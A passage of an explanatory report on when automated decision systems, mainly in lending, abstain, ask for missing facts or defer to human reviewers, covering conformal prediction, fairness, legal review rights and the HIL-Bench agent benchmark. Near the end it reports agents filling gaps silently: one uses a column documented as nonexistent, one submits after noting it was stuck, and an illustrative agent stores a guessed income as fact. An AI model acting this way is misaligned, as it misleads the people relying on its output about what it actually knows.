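Filling in a typical value can hide missing data from the abstention rule. Suppose applicants are split equally among low, middle and high incomes, and the three groups default at rates of 16, 4 and 2 percent. If an applicant's income is blank and the lender knows nothing else relevant, the right estimate of the default risk is the average of the three rates, 7.3 percent. Under the lender's thresholds above, the application should go to review, where a payslip could supply the missing income. A system that fills in the median income instead estimates the risk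 at 4 percent and approves the application automatically.

### Looking for unfamiliar cases directly

Some tools check whether the training data include anyone like the applicant, regardless of the predicted outcome. A distance check measures how far the new application is from the nearest past ones, and a density check estimates how common similar applications were. Either can run as a filter before the predictor, so a lender can add one to an existing system without retraining it. However, Hendrickx and colleagues note that a separate filter has no information about where the predictor makes mistakes.

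A distance check would catch the fishing-season applicant, whose income is far outside the training data. It would miss the applicant with the blank income, because filling the blank with the median puts that applicant in the middle of the past cases. Some distance measures do handle blanks. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) uses the Heterogeneous Euclidean-Overlap Metric, which conventionally counts a missing value as the largest possible difference on that field. The check can then detect the blank, but it also treats two applicants with the same blank as completely different on that field. People without a credit file would still look unfamiliar even after the lender had made thousands of loans to them.

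An *ensemble* is a set of models trained on different samples of the data or from different random starting points. When the models disagree about an applicant, the data probably don't determine the prediction. Ten models might all put the first of the two 20 percent applicants between 19 and 21 percent, while their estimates for the second range from 5 to 35 percent.

Models of the same type can also make the same error. If ten logistic regressions reduce the odds of default by between 22 and 30 percent for each extra 1,000 dollars of income, all ten put the fishing-season applicant's risk below 0.02 percent. Even on familiar cases, disagreement doesn't always predict errors better than ordinary confidence does. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared ordinary confidence with a related method that runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much its answers vary. When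 the network decided 60 percent of the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection, the error rate was 10 percent with ordinary confidence and more than 20 percent with the variation method.

| Applicant | Confidence | Distance from past cases | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| A close call with thousands of similar borrowers | Low | Small | Agrees |
| Someone from a group with very few past loans | Same as for a well-known group with that estimate | Depends on the facts recorded | Disagrees |
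| Fishing-season worker | Very high | Large | Can agree |
| Blank income filled with the median | High | Small | Agrees |

None of these checks catches the last applicant, but the lender easily can if it records which values it filled in. It can then score the application with a low, a middle and a high income and abstain if the decision changes. It shouldn't abstain on every blank, however, because it already knows the answer when an applicant is absent from a complete register.

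### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of possible outcomes instead of a single one. The lender sets aside $n$ past loans with known results, the calibration cases, and chooses a score for how strange an outcome would be for a given applicant. One simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that outcome. For each possible outcome $y$ of a new application, the lender calculates

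$$\text{p-value}(y) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration cases at least as strange}}{n+1}$$

and keeps every outcome whose p-value is above a chosen level $\varepsilon$.

Suppose there are 99 calibration cases, $\varepsilon$ is 10 percent, and the model gives an applicant an 8 percent chance of default. The outcome "default" has a strangeness of 0.92, and four calibration cases were at least that strange. Its p-value is 5 percent, which is below $\varepsilon$, so the lender drops it. "Repay" has a strangeness of 0.08, and 70 calibration cases were at least that strange. Its p-value is 71 percent, so the lender keeps it. The set contains only "repay", and the lender can approve the application.

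The guarantee is that if the calibration cases and the new case are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, then

$$P(\text{the set contains the true outcome}) \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

The coverage guarantee holds for any model, although a bad model will produce many sets that contain both outcomes. The guaranteed probability is an average over random draws of the calibration cases and the new applicant, so it doesn't apply to the technician in particular, or to people without a credit file as a group. The guarantee also doesn't cover anyone from a new population, because they aren't exchangeable with the calibration cases.

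Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, use these sets to decide when to abstain. Their system issues a decision only if the set contains exactly one outcome. Two outcomes mean that the case is ambiguous, and an empty set means that neither outcome resembles past experience. The error rate on decided cases is then

$$\frac{\varepsilon - P(\text{empty set})}{P(\text{one outcome})}.$$

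If $\varepsilon$ is 10 percent, no sets are empty, and half of the sets contain one outcome, then the error rate on decided cases is 20 percent. A set with both outcomes can't be wrong, so all the errors fall on the applicants who get a decision. A lender that reads "90 percent guaranteed" as a 10 percent error rate on its automatic decisions would be off by a factor of two. The formula is exact for a version of the method that is updated with each outcome before the next case. A lender that calibrates only once needs a further adjustment, which Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues say earlier papers left out.

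The strangeness score determines whether an unfamiliar applicant gets an empty set. With the simple score above, the fishing-season applicant gets the set "repay" and an automatic approval, because the score is based on the model's misplaced confidence. A score based on the distance to the nearest past borrower with the same outcome would make both outcomes look strange and could leave the set empty. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues tried this kind of score on a small public dataset. At most about 40 percent of cases got a single outcome, so the system had to abstain on the rest.

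### When the average guarantee fails a group

Suppose 5 percent of applicants have no credit file. If the sets contain the true outcome for only 52 percent of them and for 92 percent of the other applicants, the average is 90 percent and the guarantee holds.

A lender can instead compare each new applicant only with calibration cases from the same group, so that each group has its own guarantee. But the smallest possible p-value with $n$ cases is $1/(n+1)$. With eight past borrowers who have no file, that is 11 percent, so at an $\varepsilon$ of 10 percent the lender can never rule out either outcome and always abstains. It needs at least nine such borrowers before it can decide about anyone in the group, and many more before the sets are useful. An earlier rule approved all of these borrowers, so the guarantee covers only new applicants who resemble them.

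Missing data greatly increases the number of groups. An application with 20 fields that can each be blank has more than a million possible patterns of gaps, and most of them will never appear among the calibration cases. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) proposes creating suitable comparisons artificially. If the technician has no bureau score, the lender fills in the other gaps in the calibration cases, then hides the bureau score in all of them. People who really lack a score may differ from people whose score has been hidden, so the method gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble people who really lack one. Its results depend on how well the lender can estimate those weights.

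*Beyond Imputation* (Fan, Vo and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method that leaves missing values blank. It uses decision trees that accept blanks, and describes each case by where it ends up in every tree and which fields are missing. A threshold that varies with this description determines how wide each prediction has to be. One version keeps the guarantee whenever a particular field is missing, and another keeps it for each pattern of missing fields that occurs among the calibration cases. For unseen patterns, the guarantee is only approximate.

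The researchers tested the method on intensive care records with 300 measurements per patient, predicting a range for the length of stay that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with filled-in values and missingness indicators instead of the trees. That version reached 89 percent overall but fell below 90 percent for 27 of the 50 patterns of gaps in the test data. Chance alone would put many patterns below the target, because the 2,331 test patients averaged only about 47 per pattern. The average shortfall is better evidence. Across patterns, it was 4.9 percentage points with filled-in values and less than 0.5 with the trees, for ranges of almost the same width. Adding indicators to imputed data therefore didn't make the predictions reliable for every kind of gap. The new method did worst on patterns that were also rare among the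 calibration cases.

### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

Abstaining can lower a system's overall error rate without lowering it for every group. *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* cites earlier experiments on several real datasets that found abstention can magnify disparities between groups. The following example of a made-up lender shows how.

| | Large group | Small group |
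|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors if the system decides every case | 120 (12%) | 22 (22%) |
| Applicants with a high-confidence prediction | 700 | 50 |
| Errors among those | 21 (3%) | 10 (20%) |

If the system decides only the high-confidence cases, the error rate falls from 12 to 3 percent for the large group but only from 22 to 20 percent for the small group. The gap between them grows from 10 to 17 percentage points. The small group also gets fewer automatic decisions.

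This happens because the model learned mainly from the large group. In that group, irregular income might usually mean trouble repaying, while in the small group it comes from seasonal work and people repay. The more irregular a seasonal worker's income, the more confidently the model predicts a default that won't happen. Abstaining removes the cases near the threshold but keeps these confident mistakes. If 15 of the small group's 22 errors were high-confidence, abstaining would raise its error rate to 30 percent.

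Abstention tends to help every group if the model starts out about equally accurate for all of them, so one remedy is to improve the model first. *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* proves that training the model to meet a condition called sufficiency can also reduce the disparities. Under this condition, people with the same score have the same chance of each outcome whatever their group. High-confidence decisions would then need to have the same error rate in both columns of the table. This is hard to check for small groups, because ten errors in 50 cases are consistent with a true error rate from about 11 to 33 percent. A lender also may not know who belongs to which group.

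*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects that confidence rules penalise small groups for being small. Its alternative abstains only when the data contain enough evidence to reject both possible predictions for a group. When a group is too small to tell, the system uses broader groups that include its members. The technician would therefore get a decision, perhaps based on salaried hospital workers in general. This avoids penalising people for belonging to a small group, but the system can no longer use abstention to flag a lack of data.

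### Whether abstaining is neutral

Abstaining is safe for the applicant only if waiting does them no harm, though developers often treat it as the cautious choice because a system that makes no decision can't make a wrong one. If the technician's car has broken down and the next hospital shift starts tonight, a loan that arrives in a week is no use, and abstaining has the same effect today as refusing. It can even be worse, since a refused applicant gets reasons and knows to try another lender.

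The first section compared a rule that decided 800 of 1,000 applications and got 40 wrong with a stricter one that decided 600 and got 15 wrong. The stricter rule avoids 25 errors by withholding 200 more decisions, of which 175 would have been right. If 120 of those 175 were approvals and half of those 120 applicants needed the money that day, 60 people who should have had a loan go without one, and the error rate on decided cases doesn't count them.

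Sargeant and colleagues make a version of this argument under UK law. They describe a hypothetical lender that withholds uncertain predictions from its loan officers. Applicants from under-represented groups more often have noisy or incomplete records, so the lender sends them to manual review more often, where they wait longer and depend more on which officer they get. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits a neutral rule that puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. They argue that an abstention threshold could break this law, especially when the lender could have recalibrated its model or set different thresholds for different groups. They prefer showing the officer the uncertain prediction with a warning, though they accept that officers may misread the warning and turn down people whom the model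 would have approved.

This is an analysis of the statute, not a court's ruling, and the size of the disadvantage depends on the lender. The threshold measures uncertainty by how close the predicted probability is to 50 percent. Some members of a group with little data may therefore wait for a review because their predictions are close to 50 percent, while others are automatically refused because of confident predictions that the data don't support.

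A lender can include the applicant's losses in Chow's rule by making $d$ depend on the deadline. If an error carries a loss of 4 and a delay a loss of 1, the confidence threshold is 75 percent. If the loss from a delay is 2 or more because the applicant needs an answer today, the system should issue its best decision straight away.

What happens during the wait matters just as much. A benefit claimant whose payments continue loses little when the system abstains. The technician has no loan while waiting, so the delay favours the lender unless the lender offers something in the meantime, such as a small advance to repair the car.

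## Asking for the missing fact or referring the case to a person

When a lender's system abstains on the technician's application, someone still has to decide it. Often the easiest way is to get the missing fact. A payslip would show the technician's income and employer within minutes, and a report from a foreign credit bureau might show past loans.

### What an answer is worth

A fact is worth asking for only if some possible answer would change the decision. The *value of information* is the expected gain from a better decision minus the cost of asking. If $x$ stands for the facts the lender has, $z$ for the missing one, $U(a)$ for the expected result of action $a$, and $c$ for the cost of asking, then

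$$\text{value of asking} = E\Big[\max_a U(a \mid x, z)\Big] - \max_a U(a \mid x) - c.$$

Suppose again that a lender earns 100 dollars on a repaid loan and loses 900 on a default, so it breaks even at a default rate of 10 percent. Applicants without a file default at 12 percent, so the lender refuses them all and earns nothing. Of these applicants, 60 percent have steady jobs and default at 5 percent, while the other 40 percent default at 22.5 percent. Requesting and checking a payslip costs 10 dollars. If the lender asks for payslips, it approves only the people with steady jobs and expects to earn 50 dollars on each of them. Averaged over everyone it asks, that is 30 dollars per applicant, or 20 after paying for the check.

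Now suppose the two default rates are 10.5 and 14.25 percent. The payslip still predicts default, but the lender would refuse both groups, so asking would waste 10 dollars.

The cost of asking should include the applicant's time and loss of privacy, or the lender will ask for too much. Some applicants also won't reply. If a fifth of applicants never send a payslip, for reasons unrelated to their jobs, and the lender refuses them, the value of asking falls from 20 dollars to 14.

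The value of checking an applicant also depends on what else the lender could do with the money. *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2019) describes a public lender with 2,000 dollars and 13 applicants. A loan costs 400 dollars, and a closer check on an applicant costs 50. Five applicants have full credit histories, and a loan to any of them produces a social benefit of 750 dollars. The other eight have no history. A loan to one of them is equally likely to produce a benefit of 1,000 dollars or nothing, and only a check reveals which.

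If the lender checks nobody, it lends to the five people with full histories, for a total benefit of 3,750 dollars. If it checks all eight of the others, it has 1,600 dollars left to lend. It lends this to the four good risks it expects to find, for a total benefit of 4,000 dollars, and the five people with full histories get no loans. Checking is not worthwhile if it costs more than about 67 dollars a person.

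Cai and colleagues recommend checking people whose cases are close enough that the result could change the decision. They tested this on 1,000 German credit records, in a simulation where the lender at first knew nothing about individual applicants who didn't own their homes. When the lender had to produce 50,000 dollars of benefit for that group, checking raised the total benefit by 17 percent, from 102,000 to 119,000 dollars. The simulation treats a model's estimates of creditworthiness as the truth, so a real check would probably reveal less.

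### Questions that lead to other questions

Some questions are useful only because they help the lender choose what to ask next. The country where the technician last borrowed may not predict repayment, but the lender can use it to work out which foreign bureau to contact. *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data* (Rezvan, Schütz and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple problem of this kind. The answer to one question determines which of two others will reveal the outcome, so asking two questions in the right order always gives the correct prediction. For the same total cost, a system can ask a single question that gives the correct prediction 75 percent of the time.

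A system that values each question separately chooses the single one, because the first step of the better plan leaves it guessing. Gaps in past records can lead a system that plans ahead into the same mistake. If the follow-up answer is missing from a share $p$ of past records and the system takes no account of this, it estimates the accuracy of the two-step plan as

$$(1-p) \times 1 + p \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \tfrac{p}{2}.$$

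When more than half of the follow-up answers are missing, this figure is below 75 percent and the system learns to skip the better plan. Collecting more records with the same gaps doesn't help. The system could learn only from complete records, but if each of 20 fields is blank at random in 30 percent of records, about 8 records in 10,000 are complete.

In many of Rezvan and colleagues' experiments, using a model to fill the gaps with plausible answers recovered the lost performance. Their proofs assume that values are missing completely at random. That assumption would fail if, for example, loan officers had requested foreign reports only from applicants they already doubted.

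### Referring cases where the reviewer does better

If the applicant can't supply a useful document, the system can refer the case to a reviewer. Under Chow's rule, it refers cases where its prediction is uncertain. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) criticises this rule for ignoring how good the reviewer is. Its example is a hypothetical skin-cancer model that is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. The paper proposes *learning to defer*, which trains the system to refer a case when the reviewer is likely to do better.

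Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule when every error costs the same. If $M$ is the reviewer's decision, $y$ the correct one, and $c(x)$ the cost of the reviewer's time as a fraction of the cost of an error, the system should refer the case if

$$P(M = y \mid x) - c(x) \ge \max_{k} P(y = k \mid x).$$

The right-hand side is the chance that the system's own best decision is correct. The table compares this rule with a confidence threshold of 75 percent for three invented applicants and leaves out the cost of review.

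| Applicant | System right | Reviewer right | Confidence threshold | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician, when the reviewer sees the same empty file | 60% | 55% | Refer | Decide |
| Seasonal worker whose tax returns the reviewer can read | 65% | 85% | Refer | Refer |
| Employee with conflicting addresses, whom the reviewer can phone | 80% | 95% | Decide | Refer |

Madras and colleagues proved that the two approaches are equivalent if the reviewer does equally well on every case. They also showed why the difference matters for fairness. If loan officers underrate immigrants, a system that refers immigrants more often because their files contain little information exposes them to more of that bias. Their experiments used simulated decision-makers, some of them biased or inconsistent.

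To estimate how often reviewers are right, the lender needs past cases with both a reviewer's decision and a known outcome. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that selective labels make this difficult, because nobody learns whether a purchase that an analyst declined was fraudulent. *PixSim* (2026) presents a payment fraud simulator that avoids this problem by recording whether each simulated payment was fraudulent, even if it was blocked. A real lender can't record how applicants it declined would have repaid. If its reviewers have handled few applicants without a file, it also has little evidence about how well they judge such applicants, just as it has little evidence about those applicants' risk.

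Mozannar and Sontag train the predictor and the referral rule together, so that the predictor can specialise in cases the reviewer finds hard. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) object that such a system is fragile because, when reviewers are away, it has to decide the cases it learned to leave to them. Alves and colleagues train the two parts separately, which seems safer for a lender that relies on a small team to review unusual applicants.

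### When reviewers have limited time

This rule would send every case to a reviewer who is better than the system at everything, which is impossible if there are thousands, so the lender has to compare cases with each other. If it can review only 100, it should refer the 100 where review brings the largest expected gain, which may not be the 100 least certain. It can get the same result by raising $c(x)$ by the same amount for every case until only 100 qualify.

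Limited time also affects which reviewer should get which cases. Suppose a lender has 50 simple and 50 difficult applications, and two officers who can each handle 50. The senior officer gets 95 percent of simple cases and 90 percent of difficult ones right. The junior officer gets 94 and 60 percent right. Although the senior officer is better at both, the lender should give the simple cases to the junior officer and the difficult ones to the senior officer. The two will then make about 92 correct decisions, compared with about 78 if they swap.

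Alves and colleagues built a system that makes such assignments. It estimates each analyst's chance of error on each case, then finds the assignment with the lowest total cost of errors that keeps everyone within their workload. The lender sets the workload limits when it uses the system, so it can adjust them for holidays and shifts without retraining. In tests on fraud alerts with nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4 percent compared with other approaches. Real analysts get tired and change their habits, so the benefit could differ in a working office.

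### The choice for 1,000 applicants without files

Suppose 1,000 people without a credit file apply, and the lender earns 100 dollars on each repaid loan and loses 900 on each default. Its reviewers approve 90 percent of the people who would repay and 50 percent of those who would default. Each review costs 30 dollars.

At a default rate of 8 percent, 920 of the applicants would repay and 80 would default. The reviewers approve 828 of those who would repay and 40 of those who would default. The lender earns 82,800 dollars, loses 36,000 on defaults and spends 30,000 on reviews, leaving 16,800.

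| Route | Result at 8% default | Result at 12% default |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | +20,000 | −20,000 |
| Review everyone, at 30 dollars a case | +16,800 | −4,800 |
| Review everyone, at 20 dollars a case | +26,800 | +5,200 |
| Decline everyone | 0 | 0 |

When a review costs 30 dollars, the lender should approve everyone at 8 percent and decline everyone at 12 percent. When it costs 20, review is best in both cases. In general, if $q$ is the default rate and $c$ the cost of a review in dollars, review is the best of the three routes when

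$$\frac{10 + c}{460} < q < \frac{90 - c}{540}.$$

If review costs 30 dollars a case, this range runs from about 8.7 to 11.1 percent. At 20 dollars, it widens to about 6.5 to 13 percent. Above 36 dollars, review is never the best choice for the lender.

Review becomes more attractive when the lender doesn't know the default rate. Suppose 8 and 12 percent are equally likely. Approving everyone and declining everyone both have an expected profit of zero, but reviewing everyone at 30 dollars a case has an expected profit of 6,000 dollars. Review is therefore the best of the three choices, although it wasn't the best at either known rate.

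Asking for a document can be better still. In the first example, requesting payslips would earn the lender 20,000 dollars from 1,000 applicants at a 12 percent default rate, more than any route in the table. The lender should therefore request payslips first and consider review only for people who can't supply one.

The table leaves out the applicants' losses. At 12 percent, declining everyone turns away 880 people who would have repaid. Reviewing at 30 dollars a case would get 792 of them a loan and cost the lender 4,800 dollars, or about 6 dollars per good borrower. A public lender might consider that good value, although 60 people would also receive loans they couldn't repay.

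### Whether reviewers know anything the model doesn't

These results depend on reviewers being able to tell applicants who will repay from those who will default. At the 8 percent default rate, the reviewers approve 868 people. If they picked 868 at random, the lender would lose 12,640 dollars instead of earning 16,800.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) measures the value of an AI system's information by how much it could improve a person's decisions beyond what their own information allows. The same measure can be applied to a human reviewer. A loan officer who can phone an applicant's employer has access to evidence the model lacks, but one who only reads the same incomplete file can at most interpret it better. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) found that AI models that supplied more of the information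 people lacked improved their decisions more.

*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) explains that American car lenders' software approves or rejects many applications itself and sends others to a credit analyst. These include applications with incomplete or inconsistent data, such as a Social Security number that doesn't match the address. The analyst can contact the car dealer to clear up the problem.

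Khoei then compared human and automated decisions before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, using about 180,000 loans from the finance companies of Nissan and Volkswagen. Both companies automated more decisions once an applicant's FICO score passed certain cutoffs. Borrowers just above and just below a cutoff were otherwise similar, so Khoei estimated the effect of automation by comparing them. Before the pandemic, default rates did not differ significantly. During the pandemic, the default rate for automated loans was higher by 3.6 percentage points within 12 months, 9.1 within 24 and 14.3 within 36.

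These effects are surprisingly large, since average default rates in the sample were only 0.3, 1.4 and 2.7 percent over the same periods. Passing a cutoff raised the chance of an automated decision by only about 8 percentage points, and the method scales up the resulting small differences in defaults. A broader comparison between lenders found smaller effects, with defaults at fully automated lenders rising by 1.2, 1.9 and 2.6 percentage points more than at lenders that also used human underwriters.

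Khoei attributes the gap in defaults to people responding to the news while the software kept applying patterns from before the pandemic. Human underwriters made smaller loans with shorter terms and may have discounted credit scores that government relief had inflated. Automated loans also carried higher interest rates, which may have caused some of the extra defaults. The gap narrowed over the next three years, probably because lenders updated their models.

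This is good evidence that people can help when a model faces conditions its data don't cover. It doesn't show that they are good at judging applicants without credit files, because the borrowers near the cutoffs all had credit scores. The data also include only approved loans, so Khoei couldn't count how many good borrowers the underwriters refused. In normal times the software may be better. Khoei cites a randomised experiment by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2024) in which algorithmic underwriting of car loans produced higher profits and fewer defaults than human underwriting.

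Lenders couldn't easily move more work to people when the pandemic began. Those that used both automated and human underwriting reduced the automated share of their loans by only 2.6 percentage points. Khoei attributes this to full workloads and the time it takes to hire and train underwriters.

### What to tell the reviewer

The lender also has to decide whether reviewers should see the model's prediction. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with 198 people recruited online. Each person looked at 80 photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti and judged whether each one contained an animal. A model had deferred on all 80, and the researchers chose them so that its best guess was right half the time.

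| Message shown with the photograph | Share of correct judgments |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | About 56% |
| Both | About 59% |

(The last two figures follow from averages in the paper.) Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder when they knew the model had deferred. Compared with no message, showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on photographs the model got wrong and raised it by 5.1 points on those it got right. If those effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would help only if the model was right on more than about 63 percent of the cases it referred.

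People also tended to struggle with the same photographs as the model. Without seeing its prediction, they were correct about 66 percent of the time on photographs the model got right and about half the time on those it got wrong. A lender therefore shouldn't assume that reviewers who do well on ordinary applications will do equally well on the ones the system refers to them.

Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will hold for other datasets, uses or levels of expertise. A loan officer has more training than most of the study's participants and can look for more evidence, so a lender would have to run its own test.

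### Withholding a prediction or showing it with a warning

Sargeant and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, argue that in the UK a lender may be discriminating unlawfully if it withholds uncertain predictions from its loan officers. The lender could defend the rule as a proportionate way to reduce mistakes, but it would need evidence that officers make fewer errors without the prediction and that no other method would work with less harm.

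This would be *indirect discrimination*, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Sargeant and colleagues think a claim of *direct* discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, would probably fail. A prediction's uncertainty reflects things like data quality and model fit, so it is only indirectly linked to a protected characteristic.

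On whether officers make fewer errors alone, research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) has been cited as evidence that most lenders who override an algorithm do no better than chance or favour people who are already advantaged. The research was about bail judges, so it is only indirect evidence about lending. A small group of the judges outperformed the algorithm, but an employer would have trouble identifying such people in advance.

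Showing the officer the prediction with a warning keeps all applicants in the same process and doesn't discard information, so Sargeant and colleagues consider it more likely to pass the proportionality test. But if officers misread the warnings and wrongly refused members of a protected group more often than others, the warnings could be unlawful too. Sargeant and colleagues say that whether the warnings are lawful depends on evidence from each lender, and that nobody has established whether warnings improve decisions.

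Bondi and colleagues' results suggest that the legally safer design may be less accurate. Their participants were right about 59 percent of the time when they saw a prediction and a notice that the model had deferred, compared with 62 percent when they saw only the notice. A lender that found the same pattern among its own officers could better justify withholding predictions by showing that this reduced mistakes.

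A warning can also have little effect. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to see a defendant's computer-generated risk score at sentencing if five written warnings came with it. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings made judges more sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate such tools and tend to shift their judgment toward the score.

### Rights to human review

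Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, state their case and contest the decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit bureau's score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

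The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit goes further by giving consumers a right to human intervention when a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. They can ask for an explanation, express their own view and request a review. The directive requires national rules to take effect on November 20, 2026.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK's version of the GDPR. Software may now make most significant decisions alone unless it uses especially sensitive data, such as health records. A company has to tell the person about the decision and let them respond, contest it and get a human to intervene. These safeguards apply only if the original decision had no "meaningful human involvement".

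Sargeant and colleagues warn that this encourages lenders to add a reviewer who approves whatever the software recommends. The lender might then avoid the safeguards without giving applicants a real review, and a reviewer who does intervene may introduce new bias. Sargeant and colleagues recommend that lenders record whether the reviewer agreed with the prediction and why.

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk and requires oversight by people who understand a system's limits and can override it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for credit assessment and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

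A right to review helps the technician only if the reviewer can consider new evidence. The *Automated Decision-Making Standard* of New Zealand's welfare agency, the Ministry of Social Development, requires human review of automated decisions that people challenge. Under the standard, last reviewed in 2026, reviewers must have the power to correct a decision and to look beyond the details the software used. Such a reviewer could accept the explanation that a MiDAS claimant never had a chance to give.

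### When to ask, apply a default, refer or decline

The best route depends on whether anyone can get the missing fact, what a mistake would cost, and what a reviewer could add.

| Route | Conditions that favour it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | An answer could change the decision, the applicant can supply it without much trouble, and the lender can check it | The technician has a payslip, and steady jobs go with much lower default rates |
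| Apply a neutral default | Nobody can get the fact in time, people can't gain by hiding it, and a mistake is cheap or reversible | An insurer charges the technician an average premium until renewal |
| Refer | A reviewer can get or interpret evidence that the system can't, has time before the applicant's deadline, and improves the decision by more than the review costs | An officer who knows the foreign bureau reads the technician's report |
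| Decline | The expected loss is too high on the best available evidence, and neither asking nor reviewing is worth its cost | The default rate is 12 percent, a review costs 30 dollars, and no document separates good risks from bad ones |

A lender can combine these routes. If the technician's foreign report will take three weeks to arrive and the car has already broken down, the lender could approve a small loan for the repair now and decide on the rest when the report comes.

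## AI agents that lack information

An AI *agent* is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a database or a web search, whereas a credit model simply receives a file and returns a number. A missing fact often becomes apparent only halfway through the agent's task. The agent can then search for the fact, assume a value, ask someone or stop.

Suppose a lender's agent is preparing the hospital technician's application. As in the earlier example, debt payments of 1,500 dollars a month take 30 percent of the technician's income, and the lender's limit is 36 percent. The payslip shows 2,308 dollars but not the period it covers. The hospital pays every two weeks, but the agent assumes the figure is monthly, so the debts seem to take 65 percent of income. The agent refuses the loan, drafts a letter about excessive debt and saves the wrong income in the lender's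 database, where other software will use it as fact. The later steps follow correctly from the agent's assumption, but neither the letter nor the database shows that the agent guessed.

The risk of a mistake grows with the number of gaps in an agent's information. An agent that handles each gap correctly 80 percent of the time will get all four right in only 41 percent of tasks with four gaps.

### Withholding facts from coding and database agents

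*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), published in April by researchers at the data company Scale AI, tests whether agents ask for help when they should. The researchers took 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks that leading models could mostly solve, and put three to five gaps in each. Some gaps were missing facts. For example, one question about motor racing asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Other gaps were ambiguous or contradictory requests, such as one for patients who were both middle-aged and geriatric. The annotators excluded gaps that an agent could fill by looking something up or guessing from common practice.

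Agents usually had to start work before they could notice that a detail was missing. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for 61 percent of the missing details when it could inspect the database, but only 11 percent when it had just the written request.

The agents could put questions to a simulated human, played by another language model. It gave the missing fact if a question targeted one of the gaps and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues scored the questions with a measure they call Ask-F1:

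$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{questions on target}}{\text{all questions}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{gaps asked about}}{\text{all gaps}}, \qquad \text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

An agent that asks 50 questions and uncovers four of five missing pieces of information has a recall of 80 percent but a precision of 8 percent, so its Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is only 14.5 percent.

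The four main models solved 75 to 89 percent of tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the facts, but 4 to 24 percent when they had to decide when to ask for missing information. The table gives the results for the database tasks.

| Model | Solved with all facts | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
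| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |

Claude's recall was 61 percent, but its success rate was much lower because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 61 percent chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four in about 14 percent of attempts. Given three attempts, it would find all four at least once about 36 percent of the time, which is close to the 39 percent Claude achieved.

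On the coding tasks, these four models each solved at most 9.4 percent and asked about at most 37 percent of the gaps. GPT-5.5, in the paper's longer list of results, solved 32 percent and asked about 55 percent. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned ordinary programming practice so well that they fill gaps with the usual choice, even when it is wrong for the task.

The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom detected that anything was missing. In one case, GPT-5.4 used the column "economic_resilience" to represent "stable economic conditions", even though it had documentation stating that the column did not exist in the live database. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

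### The strongest models of late 2026

Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' live results page, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 solves 79.7 percent of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 solves 77.3 percent and Grok 4.7 solves 76.0 percent. With margins of error above 4 points, these three are practically tied. GPT-6 Astra solves 65.3 percent and Gemini 4 Argon 62.0 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 percent on the page but 24 percent in the paper, so the page's figures are best compared only with each other. On the page, the best score has roughly doubled since Opus 4.6. Some of that gain could come from training on the test, since 200 of the 300 tasks are public.

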